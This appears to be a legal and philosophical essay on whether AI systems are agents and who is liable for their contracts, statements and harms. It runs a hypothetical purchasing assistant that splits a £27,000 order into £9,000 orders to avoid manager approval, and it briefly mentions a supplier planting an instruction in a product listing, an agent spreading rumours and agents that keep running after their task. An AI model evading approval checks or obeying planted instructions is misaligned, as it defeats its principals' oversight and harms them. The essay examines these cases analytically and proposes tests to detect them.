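Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Their test requires experiments, which for a thermostat would go roughly as follows:

1. List the variables: the thermostat's signal, the heater's output and the room's temperature. Each has a "mechanism", which determines how it depends on the variables before it.
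2. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and give the system a chance to find out. For example, rewire the heater so that it cools the room.
3. Check whether the rule behind the signal changes. An installed thermostat keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it is not an agent.
4. If the rule does change, disconnect the signal from the heater and repeat the experiment. A system that adapts for the sake of the consequences should stop responding when its signal no longer has any.
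5. To find out which consequence it is pursuing for its own sake, cut the links between each outcome and later ones.

The answer changes if the thermostat's designers count as part of the system. They would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most systems trained through rewards (reinforcement learning), the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts.

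The firm could use the same procedure to find out why its purchasing assistant split the £27,000 order. The main variables are the sizes of the orders, whether the ordering system holds them for approval, and when the goods arrive. The firm sets up many copies of the situation. In half, the ordering system adds together all orders to the same supplier and holds them if the total is above £10,000, and the documents the assistant reads explain this rule. If the assistant splits orders equally often in both halves, splitting is just a habit. If it splits them less often under the new rule, it was responding to the approval process.

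Next, the firm has a person rewrite every order before it goes out, and tells the assistant. If the assistant was adapting for the sake of the consequences, the difference between the two halves should disappear. Finally, the firm lets the assistant's orders take effect again but ships goods immediately, whether or not a manager has approved them. If the approval rule then no longer affects how the assistant orders, it was avoiding managers only to get the goods sooner. If it still splits orders when that keeps managers out, it is avoiding them for some other reason, which should worry the firm more.

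The algorithm that automates this procedure can miscount agents. In one example, a robot helps a person achieve a goal, and the algorithm attributes all their decisions to a single agent because they share that goal. It might do the same with a human buyer and a purchasing assistant working towards the same target.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. They also criticise the earlier algorithm because it can find an agent in one diagram of a situation but not in an equivalent diagram that leaves out the mechanisms.

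Their score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The goal-based prediction allows for different levels of competence and otherwise assumes as little as possible about the system. For each choice, one takes the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the system did and subtracts the logarithm of the probability under random choice. The score is the sum of the average differences for all the system's decisions, calculated at the level of competence that predicts best.

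Suppose a mouse can go left or right and chooses the side with the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives that side a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Predicting at random gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always chose the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score the same, because that behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

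Achieving an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is an agent than achieving a hard one. In a simulated grid, the score of a perfect policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the researchers enlarged the target from one square to three, because more policies would reach it.

The score also depends heavily on which outcomes one measures. Any fully predictable system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. For the purchasing assistant, one would instead measure prices, stock levels and delivery dates. Even then, the score may not separate means from ends. If the size of an order affects delivery only through the approval process, the assistant will score at least as high for avoiding approval as for getting goods quickly, even if it is indifferent to managers.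 The last step of the intervention test is better suited to distinguishing means from ends.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. One problem is that goals can always be specified more finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The purchasing assistant's goal is ambiguous in the same way, since the twelve-month contract may have been the cheapest option on the day but not over the year. Another problem is that agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

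Looking inside a system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about large language models, because the networks were very simple and the program saw only their weights, not their activity while running. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in the right settings, but think they describe how well an observer's model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

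### Frame-dependence

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a similar argument about agency as a whole. They adapt the conditions in *Defining Agency* and argue that none of them has an answer independent of the observer's choices:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.
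2. There are usually several reasonable places to draw the boundary. Someone holding a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it.
3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.
4. Any system can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. To exclude such cases, one needs a further principle about which goals are meaningful.
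5. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself stays the same.
6. Therefore, whether something has agency depends on a "reference frame", the set of choices that settles these questions.

Abel and colleagues argue this informally and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to later work. *Defining Agency* could reject the second premise, since on its account an agent such as a bacterium sets its own boundary. But the purchasing assistant does not set its own boundary, so this reply does not apply to it.

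One can also accept that agency depends on a frame of reference without treating every frame as equally good. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference too, but courts can still convict drivers of speeding because everyone measures speed relative to the road. There is not yet an agreed frame for agency. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, but they do not settle on a principle.

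If the boundary around the purchasing assistant contains only the model, changing the firm's approval rule does not change the system, which resembles a finished policy that no longer adapts. If the boundary also included the training process, the system would adapt, but to the developer's training data rather than to the firm's rules.

If the boundary also includes the loop, the memory and the instructions, the system can read about the new rule, store a note and stop splitting orders. That looks like the adaptation Kenton and colleagues describe, although one could still call it the same fixed model working on new text. This larger system is probably what most people mean by "the assistant", and it is the best candidate for an agent.

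If the boundary contains the whole deployment, including the ordering system and the managers who write the instructions, that larger system adapts even if the software doesn't, because somebody will eventually notice the split orders and fix the problem. But much of that adaptation comes from people, and this "agent" closely resembles the purchasing department. A court deciding which entity to count would face the same choice of boundaries.

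### Can AI be kept a tool?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Both tools and agents can calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides what to do with it. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so even a very capable AI could run in "tool mode". In an example from *Tools versus agents*, such an AI, if asked to prevent human suffering, might list killing everyone and curing all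 diseases as options without carrying out either.

The intervention test supports part of this. Google Maps displays a different route when a road closes, but it would presumably do so even if every driver ignored it. So it is not adapting for the sake of what its display brings about, and it fails the fourth step.

However, a system that only displays things, without carrying out actions, can still count as an agent rather than a tool. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed recommender that optimises predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a model of its user. This is meant to remove its incentive to change the user's opinions. But if its engineers build that model from past clicks, as is common, the system still adapts to the way its recommendations influence people.

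Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a human accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, so firms have an incentive to remove the human. He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to compute. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by only answering questions. The best agent is therefore at least as capable as the best tool, provided it learns when not to act, though this doesn't show that it is as safe.

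Karnofsky answered one version of the economic argument, in which developers build agents to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone willing to take that risk would probably ignore safety advice too, so the remedy is security measures that stop people launching unsafe agents. His reply applies better to a reckless developer than to an ordinary firm that wants its orders placed faster. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner use it as an agent, since it is one of the owner's most effective resources.

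Karnofsky's distinction describes how people deploy a system better than it describes the model inside it. The firm could have used the same model to suggest orders for a buyer to place, and it came close to this by requiring a manager to approve large orders. Waiting for approval caused the kind of delay that Branwen expects to push people towards agents, and here the delay also gave the assistant a reason to get round the manager.

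Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have revived the idea of a non-agentic system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their proposed "Scientist AI" would help researchers and serve as a guardrail on AI agents. Its judgements could stop an agent's actions without a person reading them, so the guardrail and the agent together would still be a system that acts. The intervention test suggests that the guardrail alone should count as non-agentic if its estimate of a danger would be the same whether or not anything happened as a result.

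### Who should answer

None of these tests covers who authorised, supervised or profited from a system. A human employee passes them easily, yet the employer may still be liable for harm the employee causes. Someone who carelessly installs a thermostat may be liable if it starts a fire, even though the thermostat fails the intervention test. A high score for goal-directedness doesn't make a system a legal agent either, and Desai and Riedl class even what computer scientists call agents as instruments.

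The results could still be useful evidence. If the firm had run the experiment with the approval rule before letting the assistant place orders, it might have discovered the splitting in advance, which bears on whether it took reasonable care. But the results would not settle whether the twelve-month contract binds the firm, which depends on authority.

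## Contracts and statements made through machines

Courts can hold a firm to deals made by its AI assistant without deciding whether the assistant is an agent in any sense, because contract law mostly judges agreement by what people appear to say and do. Gervais and Nay illustrate this in *The Phantom Agent* with *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. A farm owner signed a document selling the farm and later said it was a joke. The court enforced the sale because the buyer could reasonably take the owner's words and conduct seriously. If a private state of mind does not undo a contract, it matters less that nobody at the firm was thinking about the assistant's deal when it was made.

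### The machine as its user's instrument

Computer programs cannot be agents under the American Law Institute's Restatement because section 1.04 counts something as a person only if it can hold rights and owe obligations. Under the official commentary, programs are at present instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

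This rule concerns legal capacity, not intelligence. A program that bought goods as skilfully as the best human buyer would still not meet the definition, because it could not owe its principal anything. A legislature could change that by giving programs rights and duties.

Two American statutes apply the word "agent" to software without changing this position. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without a human reviewing each step. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or read the terms. Its official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it.

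The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that their actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act does not explain when actions are attributable. According to Gervais and Nay, the necessary intent comes from the decision to deploy the system for transactions.

Under these rules, the twelve-month contract binds the firm because the firm connected the assistant to suppliers, enabled it to accept their terms and set it to buy things.

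This explanation is weaker here than it is for a vending machine. The owner of a vending machine chooses the products and the prices, so switching it on shows an intention to make exactly the sales that follow. By deploying the assistant, the firm showed that it intended to buy stock, but not that it intended to commit itself for a year. Holding the firm to the contract anyway is a decision about who should bear a risk. That decision is easy to defend, because the firm chose the system, benefits from it and could have restricted it, while the supplier could do none of this.

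### Permissions and authority

A human buyer would have actual authority to sign the contract only if the buyer reasonably believed that the firm wanted it signed. The instruction "Keep stock up at the lowest cost" would give some reason to believe this, but a sensible buyer would also consider how long the firm's earlier contracts lasted and whether to ask first.

Permissions, by contrast, determine what the assistant can do, which need not match what the firm wants. A cashier with a key to the safe can take out the money, but the key does not authorise the cashier to spend it. The assistant could accept terms of any length only because the firm had built a single limit, on order value. The mismatch is even clearer with the split orders. The ordering system let each £9,000 order through, but a human buyer who understood the approval limit could not reasonably have believed that the firm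 wanted a £27,000 purchase made without its managers' approval.

To apply actual authority to software, a court would have to reinterpret the word "believes". It could ask how a reasonable human buyer would have understood the same instructions and documents. An instruction could then function much like a grant of authority, with the permissions as evidence of what the firm meant. The assistant still could not consent to act for the firm or owe it loyalty, but this hardly matters in a dispute between the firm and the supplier, since neither is trying to enforce a duty against the assistant. It matters more afterwards, because a firm can sue a human buyer who exceeds their authority, and usually so can an outsider who relied on the buyer's claim to have it, but neither can sue the assistant.

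Apparent authority depends only on the supplier's beliefs and the firm's conduct. The supplier could point out that the firm gave the assistant a company address, let it negotiate and paid for what it ordered. If all those orders were small monthly ones, the supplier would have a weaker case for believing that the assistant could sign a one-year contract.

An employee cannot normally create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. This rule is harder to apply to software. When a firm's AI assistant writes "I am authorised to sign", one could treat the statement as either the assistant's or the firm's, because the firm set up the assistant to speak for it.

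The instrument rule can therefore be harsher on the firm than agency law would be. Under agency law, a firm can escape a contract if the person buying on its behalf had neither actual nor apparent authority. It can't use that defence when the buyer is software classed as a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The firm would need another defence, such as mistake. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise companies could avoid their commitments by replacing people with software. The instrument rule already prevents this for contracts.

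Under either approach, the firm's later conduct could settle whether the contract binds it. If a manager discovered the contract and kept accepting discounted deliveries until market prices fell, the firm would probably have ratified it, meaning adopted it after it was made.

### Unexpected actions

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The model law takes effect only where a state enacts it. It covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, whose output can be unpredictable. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they did not want to imply that such systems have a will. Their official guide describes the systems as tools.

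Article 7 deals with attribution:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. A court may not refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law determines what follows from the attribution, including who is liable.

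The guide identifies the user as the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the purchasing assistant, all of these point to the firm.

Visa is working with OpenAI on agents that make purchases for people, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. The customer sets the task and receives the goods, while the companies control most of the settings, so these factors may point to different parties. The customer is probably the user under article 7, which leaves any claim against the provider to other law.

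Under Article 8, an optional exception, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some participants thought existing rules, such as those on mistake, were enough.

The firm would probably meet neither condition. It had told the assistant to minimise costs and let it accept terms, and suppliers often give discounts for long commitments. The later fall in prices is irrelevant because the guide's test concerns expectations at the time of the action. The supplier also had no obvious reason to think that the firm would be surprised. The result might differ if the assistant had ordered a thousand times the firm's usual volume, since any supplier would have wondered about such an order.

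The guide leaves unclear how specific an expectation must be to meet the "reasonably expected" test. Anyone who deploys a language model should expect it to do something odd eventually, but may have no reason to expect any particular odd contract. If the general expectation is enough, article 8 will rarely protect users of AI. If the expectation must be specific, the article will protect them more often, provided the other party had reason to suspect a problem.

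Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Even without an agreement, the firm could have told its suppliers that any commitment longer than three months needed a manager's signature. A supplier who knew this could hardly claim to have believed that the assistant could agree to twelve months.

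### What the programmer knew

The leading case on mistakes by trading programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had set the program to use a price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when it lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

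In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left its market almost empty of offers. Quoine's software then forced two customers who had traded with borrowed funds to buy ether at whatever price was available. They bought it from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, the rule that a party who is mistaken about a contract's terms may escape it if the other side knew of the mistake. Since neither program knew anything, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the majority chose the programmer's because an algorithm is bound by the parameters its programmer set and generally does only what it was programmed to do.

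WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* summarises the test as whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and had acted to exploit this. The trial court had considered only what Boonen knew when writing the program, but the Court of Appeal also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract. It found that he lacked the required knowledge. According to Asia Law Network, it also held that the mistake was about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the trades. The court ruled against Quoine by four judges to one.

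This test suits a deterministic program. Whoever writes "if there is no market data, ask for 10 bitcoin" has thought about that situation and chosen that price, which the program then applies. A court can find the rule that produced the trade and ask its author what it was for. If Boonen had chosen the figure in the hope of catching a broken exchange, that would be much like a human trader knowingly exploiting someone's error.

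Suppose a supplier leaves a zero off a price and a firm's AI purchasing assistant accepts it. Nobody wrote a rule for this. The developer's engineers have never heard of the supplier, and the employee who told the assistant to find the lowest cost was not thinking about typing errors. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count here. If courts kept looking for a programmer's knowledge, they would almost never find any, and the firm could keep a bargain that it would lose if a human buyer had noticed the error.

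The assistant's records might contain a line such as "this price looks like a mistake". This line would show that the information was in the system, but a court would still need a reason to treat it as the firm's knowledge. The Court of Appeal's longer period would help show that the firm knew only if an employee read the line before the contract was made.

The dissenting judge in *Quoine*, Jonathan Mance, preferred to ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. This test can be applied however the program arrived at its price, so it is better suited to AI systems. But it can undo a contract even when nobody behaved dishonestly, which makes automated trading less certain. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a user's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

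None of this helps the firm escape the twelve-month contract. The firm would have to show that it was mistaken about the terms and that the supplier knew. But its mistake was about future prices, or about what its own software would do, and the supplier had no reason to know of either.

### Statements to customers and the public

A machine can also cause trouble by giving false information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, though it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

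Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's paraphrase, though Schneier attributes them to Air Canada. The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

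Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

Rivers also said that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. This is right for attribution, but the source may matter for negligence. A static page needs to be checked only once, while a chatbot built on a language model may answer correctly a thousand times and then make something up. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have a better defence.

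In Germany, the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), went further in a ruling of 28 May. Two related publishing companies had complained about Google's "AI Overviews", the summaries that appear above its search results. When users searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the summaries began with "Yes" and described dubious practices, including luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. They also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The first source they cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

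German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this to the summaries, for three main reasons:

- The summaries presented the results in their own words and structure, and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.
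- The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages for claims that those owners had never made, so a narrower rule would have left them without adequate protection.

Google replied that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that users' ability to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it. It prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

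The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, but did not give them the full protection of an opinion. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression partly because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The two positions are consistent if attribution only determines who must answer for a statement, without implying that Google or anyone there believed it.

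German courts are converging on this approach less clearly than Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, which cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and did not treat them as the search engine's own commercial communication. Google told reporters it would appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Security Management, and the Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

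The disagreement between Munich and Berlin matters less for the purchasing assistant, because it speaks for the firm and does not summarise other people's websites. If it had won its discount by falsely telling the supplier that the firm planned to double its orders, there would be little doubt that the statement was the firm's. To get damages on the basis used in *Moffatt*, the supplier would still have to show that the firm was careless. The Munich court did not require fault, but it was deciding whether to stop Google from repeating the claims, not whether to compensate the publishers.

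## Products, employees and animals: the distinction in the law of harm

People injured by an AI system often have no contract with anyone who supplied or used it. They have to rely on tort law, the law of wrongs outside contracts, which already has several sets of rules for harm that a person causes through someone or something else. A court could treat the system as a carelessly used tool, as something like an employee or an animal, or as a defective product.

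Suppose the purchasing assistant also buys the firm's cleaning supplies. To save money, it switches to a floor detergent whose safety sheet warns that it gives off a poisonous gas when mixed with bleach. The firm's cleaner uses both, and the gas injures a visitor. Nobody had given the assistant any instructions about safety sheets.

| Model | What the visitor must prove | Who pays | Facts about the system that matter most |
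|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Somebody failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Whoever was careless | What it was likely to do, and how well people tested, limited and supervised it |
| Employee | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | The employer, even if it was careful | Whether it was doing its assigned work, and who controlled it |
| Animal | It was of a dangerous kind, or its keeper knew it was dangerous | The keeper, even if careful | What kind of system it is, and what it had done before |
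| Product | It was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The maker, and sometimes others in the supply chain | How safe it was, and when the defect arose |

The employee and animal models are only analogies at present, and a court or legislature would have to extend the law to use them.

### Careless use

The visitor could sue the firm in negligence for letting the assistant choose chemicals without a human check, or the developer if its model tends to miss safety warnings. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula. Omitting a precaution is careless if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

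Suppose the firm could pay someone £500 a year to check every order for chemicals, and this would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost £200,000. *PL* is then £1,000, so a careful firm would pay for the checks. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, *PL* would be £200 and the firm would not have to pay for them. Courts rarely have such figures, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula.

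*P* is hard to estimate for behaviour that nobody specified. Abungu (2026) points out that the unpredictability that helps AI agents find new solutions also lets them cause harm in ways no human explicitly foresaw. Huberman warns that machine learning could therefore leave a liability gap, with no designer, manufacturer or user at fault.

Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that calling AI "autonomous" and "unpredictable" distracts lawyers from a more serious difficulty, that many people contribute to the harm. In the example, one company trained the model, the firm wrote the instructions and the cleaner mixed the chemicals. Herbosch (2025) replies in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases, where it may be unclear how much a treatment affected a patient's recovery.

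### If the system were an employee

Vicarious liability applies even if the employer selected, trained and supervised the employee well. If a human buyer had carelessly ordered the floor cleaner without reading the safety sheet, the firm would probably have to pay. Software cannot owe anyone a duty of care, so to reach the same result for the assistant, a court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless.

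The employer is not liable if the employee was acting outside the job, or "on a frolic of his own", as an English judge said in 1834. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee with a grudge against it who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The American Law Institute's Restatement similarly excludes vicarious liability for an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

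These tests depend partly on motive, which makes them hard to apply to software. The visitor's case is easy in this respect because buying floor cleaner was the assistant's assigned work. It would be harder if the assistant had broken into a supplier's computers. If it did so to find the lowest price, the firm might well be liable, as it might be for an overzealous human buyer. If the break-in served no purpose of the firm's, the assistant might seem to be on a frolic, but it would be odd to excuse the firm because its software had malfunctioned so badly.

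It may also be unclear who the employer is when a firm uses an AI agent that another company runs. Courts have faced this problem with workers on loan. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, because the company that hired the crane could tell the driver what to move but not how to operate the controls. By analogy, a firm that tells a hired AI agent what to buy, but has no influence over how it searches or chooses, would have a good argument that the provider should be liable.

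### Domestic and wild systems

Under traditional common-law rules, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, even if they took every precaution. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew it had a dangerous tendency, though many American states now make owners liable for dog bites without such knowledge.

Liability for a wild animal depends on its species, not its individual character. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which injured a performer. The judge thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants in general are dangerous.

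AI has no obvious equivalent of a species. The same model might draft emails for one firm and run a chemical plant for another, so it makes more sense to classify systems by what they are permitted to do than by the model inside them. The purchasing assistant would probably count as domestic, since most of what it can do is spend the firm's money. The visitor would then have to show that the firm knew of a dangerous tendency, perhaps because the assistant had ignored safety sheets before or because the developer had published test results showing the problem.

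A keeper can be liable for harm caused by an animal's tendency even if the tendency appears only in certain circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), a group of frightened horses broke out of their field and caused a car crash. The House of Lords held the keepers liable under an English statute, although they had not been careless, because they knew that horses behave this way when they panic. An assistant that splits orders only when approvals are slow has a similar tendency.

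In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, a 2026 interview, the Harvard Law School lecturer Jordi Weinstock classifies AI agents by how dangerous they are and how domesticated. By "domesticated", Weinstock means that the system has a responsible owner who can control it. The combinations give four kinds of canine:

- A Pomeranian is domesticated and not very dangerous, like Air Canada's chatbot.
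- A pit bull is domesticated but dangerous, like military AI.
- A fox is wild but not very dangerous. Weinstock's example is an AI agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code.
- A wolf is both wild and dangerous, like an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner.

Weinstock says that someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. That is true of a wolf in a forest, but in animal law, classing a species as wild makes its keeper's liability stricter, so the keeper of a captive wolf is in a worse legal position than the owner of a Pomeranian. Weinstock therefore uses "wild" in a different sense. Under England's Animals Act 1971, someone who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over. If the same rule applied to AI agents, whoever released one would still be responsible for it.

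Finding that person could be difficult. Weinstock imagines agents reporting to other agents through thousands of layers, until no one can connect the harm to a human principal. Weinstock also imagines "stray" agents that keep running after their task is over. As one remedy, Weinstock suggests a digital dog collar that would identify an agent's owner. A bank's website would block any agent without one. The collar would help victims find a keeper, but it would not settle whether a keeper who is not at fault has to pay.

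### Intervening acts

Employers and animal keepers can be liable for harm they did not themselves contribute to, but a defendant in negligence must have caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* divides the usual inquiry into two stages. Lawyers first ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, then whether the conduct and the harm are connected in the right way. A later event can break the "chain of causation" at the second stage.

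In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain of causation. On their view, people who ask what caused something look for an abnormal event that explains it, and stop at the most recent one that is independent of those before it. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). A drug dealer prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The dealer was not guilty of manslaughter, because an informed adult had chosen to take the drug.

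A tool's operation does not normally break the chain of causation between its user and the harm. If someone sets a spring-gun and a victim triggers it by touching a wire, the law treats the person who set it as having killed directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this remains true if only one of the gun's six chambers is loaded. Chance alone therefore does not make a machine's behaviour an intervening act, which matters because language models can give different outputs for the same input.

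A defendant might instead compare the assistant to a bridge. Suppose someone is stabbed, and the ambulance taking the victim to hospital falls into a river because a bridge collapses. The attacker is unlikely to be legally responsible for the drowning, even though no second person made a choice. But the attacker had nothing to do with the condition of the bridge, whereas the firm set the assistant to work and gave it the ability to buy chemicals.

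The closest comparison is with people whom the defendant was supposed to control. In *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office* (1970), young offenders on an outing damaged some yachts. Their choice to do so did not necessarily break the chain of causation, because it was the sort of behaviour their supervisors should have prevented. So even if the purchasing assistant is an agent by the standards of Dennett or Davidson, its choice would not automatically excuse the firm, and that defence becomes weaker the more reason the firm had to supervise it.

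Treating a machine's choice as an intervening act would also widen the liability gap. This helps explain why some legislatures, including California's, have barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

Human acts can still affect liability. The cleaner did not know that the chemicals were dangerous together, so mixing them was not an informed choice to cause harm. By contrast, a supplier's employee who hid an instruction in the product listing to make the assistant buy the dangerous product would have acted freely and deliberately. Even then, the firm could be liable if it should have protected the assistant against such tricks.

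### Products as they leave the maker

Product liability traditionally concerns the condition of a product when it left the maker. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, makes one item different from what the maker intended. A design defect affects the whole line. To identify one, courts ask whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The third kind of defect is a lack of adequate warnings.

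A trained model's harmful behaviour does not fit well into the categories of manufacturing defect and design defect. Every copy of the model is the same, so none is flawed in the way that one cracked bottle in a batch is, and no designer specified the behaviour. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help injured people, because a maker is liable for manufacturing defects however careful it was. But a court would need a standard for deciding whether training data was adequate, because it could not compare the model with a sound copy as it can compare a cracked bottle with an intact one.

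American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, because it is intangible and companies often supply it as a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

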